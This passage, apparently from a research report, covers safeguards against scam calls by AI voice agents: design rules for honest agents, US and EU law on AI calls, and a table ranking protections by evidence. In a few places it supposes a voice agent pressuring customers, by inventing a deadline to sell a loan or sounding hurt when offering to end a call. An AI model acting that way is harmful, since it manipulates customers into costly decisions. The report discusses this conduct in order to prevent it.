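A company that hosts voice agents can see patterns across calls that no single listener can. If a new account makes hundreds of calls an hour and all of them report a problem with a bank card, the company can stop them after the first few minutes. Honest call centres also make thousands of similar calls, so the company would have to investigate before shutting down an account. Monitoring calls also intrudes on privacy, and it doesn't work if criminals run the software on their own computers. There is no public evidence yet of how many scam calls it would catch.

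### Design rules for honest agents

Developers who build voice agents for lawful businesses could give customers more room to think. Four rules follow from the research on listening and pressure.

| Rule | Finding behind it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Never invent a deadline | People in a hurry were worse at telling real from fake | Time limits on written emails and scenarios |
| Send a written summary before the customer commits | Listeners missed more false premises than readers | Recordings compared with text |
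| Pause or arrange a call-back before payment | Excitement and anger faded | Repeated mood ratings, with no test of waiting |
| Make it easy to leave | Buttons for stopping reduced fraudulent payments | Simulated banking app |

No experiment seems to have tested any of these rules in a voice agent, so their benefits there are inferred. Popoca Moran and colleagues' trial gives some extra support for the written summary, because sending the trucker a message to confirm the price would have caught the deals that agents recorded by mistake.

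Each rule can fail if a company follows its wording but ignores its purpose. A summary can leave out the fee, and an agent can sound hurt when it offers to end the call. A call-back might add pressure, because the customer may feel they have promised to agree the next day. A compulsory pause could do harm in an emergency, such as a theft in progress, so the agent could freeze the card immediately and leave any transfer until later.

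Companies could test the rules cheaply because they already make so many calls. A lender could randomly send half its customers a written summary before they accept a loan. Among those who accepted, it could then compare what share of each group cancelled within two weeks or later said they had misunderstood the terms. This would be a better measure than sales, because a fall in sales wouldn't show whether the summary had helped customers think or just put them off.

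### The law on AI calls

In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so American businesses, with some exceptions, need a person's consent before using one to call them. The rule limits who receives such calls but does little to prevent pressure during the call. A customer may have consented months earlier by ticking a box on a loan application. Criminals ignore the rule, but it can help the authorities act against the companies that carry their calls.

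The European Union also regulates the call itself. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that, since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Systems that are obviously AI are exempt, but this exception will apply to fewer voice agents as they sound more human. Disclosure greatly reduced loan sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so the requirement could matter to lawful businesses.

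AI-generated audio must also carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to the European Commission (2026). In principle, a phone could use these marks to identify an AI caller. But the marks would have to remain detectable despite the poor sound quality of a phone line, and criminals could use a system that doesn't add them.

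Lawmakers have delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most of the transparency duties went ahead in August, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Scam calls are already illegal, so the ban matters more for a lawful company whose voice agent invents a deadline to sell an expensive loan.

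Such a case would be hard to prove because a regulator would have to show that the false deadline changed people's decisions, and experiments on deadlines have had mixed results. The best evidence would probably be the company's own records, if it had compared calls with and without the deadline. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more widely only in August 2026, and there seems to be no public case about a voice agent yet.

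### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they would protect someone during a live scam call. It includes phone warnings to past victims because these warnings are the only measure here that researchers have tested with mock scam calls. A safeguard with weak evidence ranks low but may still work well.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
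| 1. Phone warnings to past victims | About half as many fell for mock scam calls | Protection can fade within weeks |
| 2. Compulsory refunds by payment firms | UK losses about 21% lower | No comparison group, and some fraud moved elsewhere |
| 3. Warnings on risky payments, with buttons for stopping | 81% less fraud in a randomised experiment | Simulated app with no live caller |
| 4. Text warnings alone | 18% less fraud in the same experiment | The effect faded, and callers can coach victims |
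| 5. Scam detection during calls | High accuracy on synthetic calls | Unknown rate of false alarms in daily use |
| 6. Caller ID authentication | Familiar callers get more answers | Scammers can use real numbers |
| 7. Payment delays | Strong emotion fades with time | No outcome data, and scammers can call again |
| 8. Design rules for voice agents | Experiments on reading, listening and time pressure | Untested in voice agents |
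| 9. Limits on voice cloning | One developer's tests of its own product | Many scams don't need a clone |
| 10. Call screening, checks for a live call, and monitoring of AI callers | Reasoning from how scams work | No trials |
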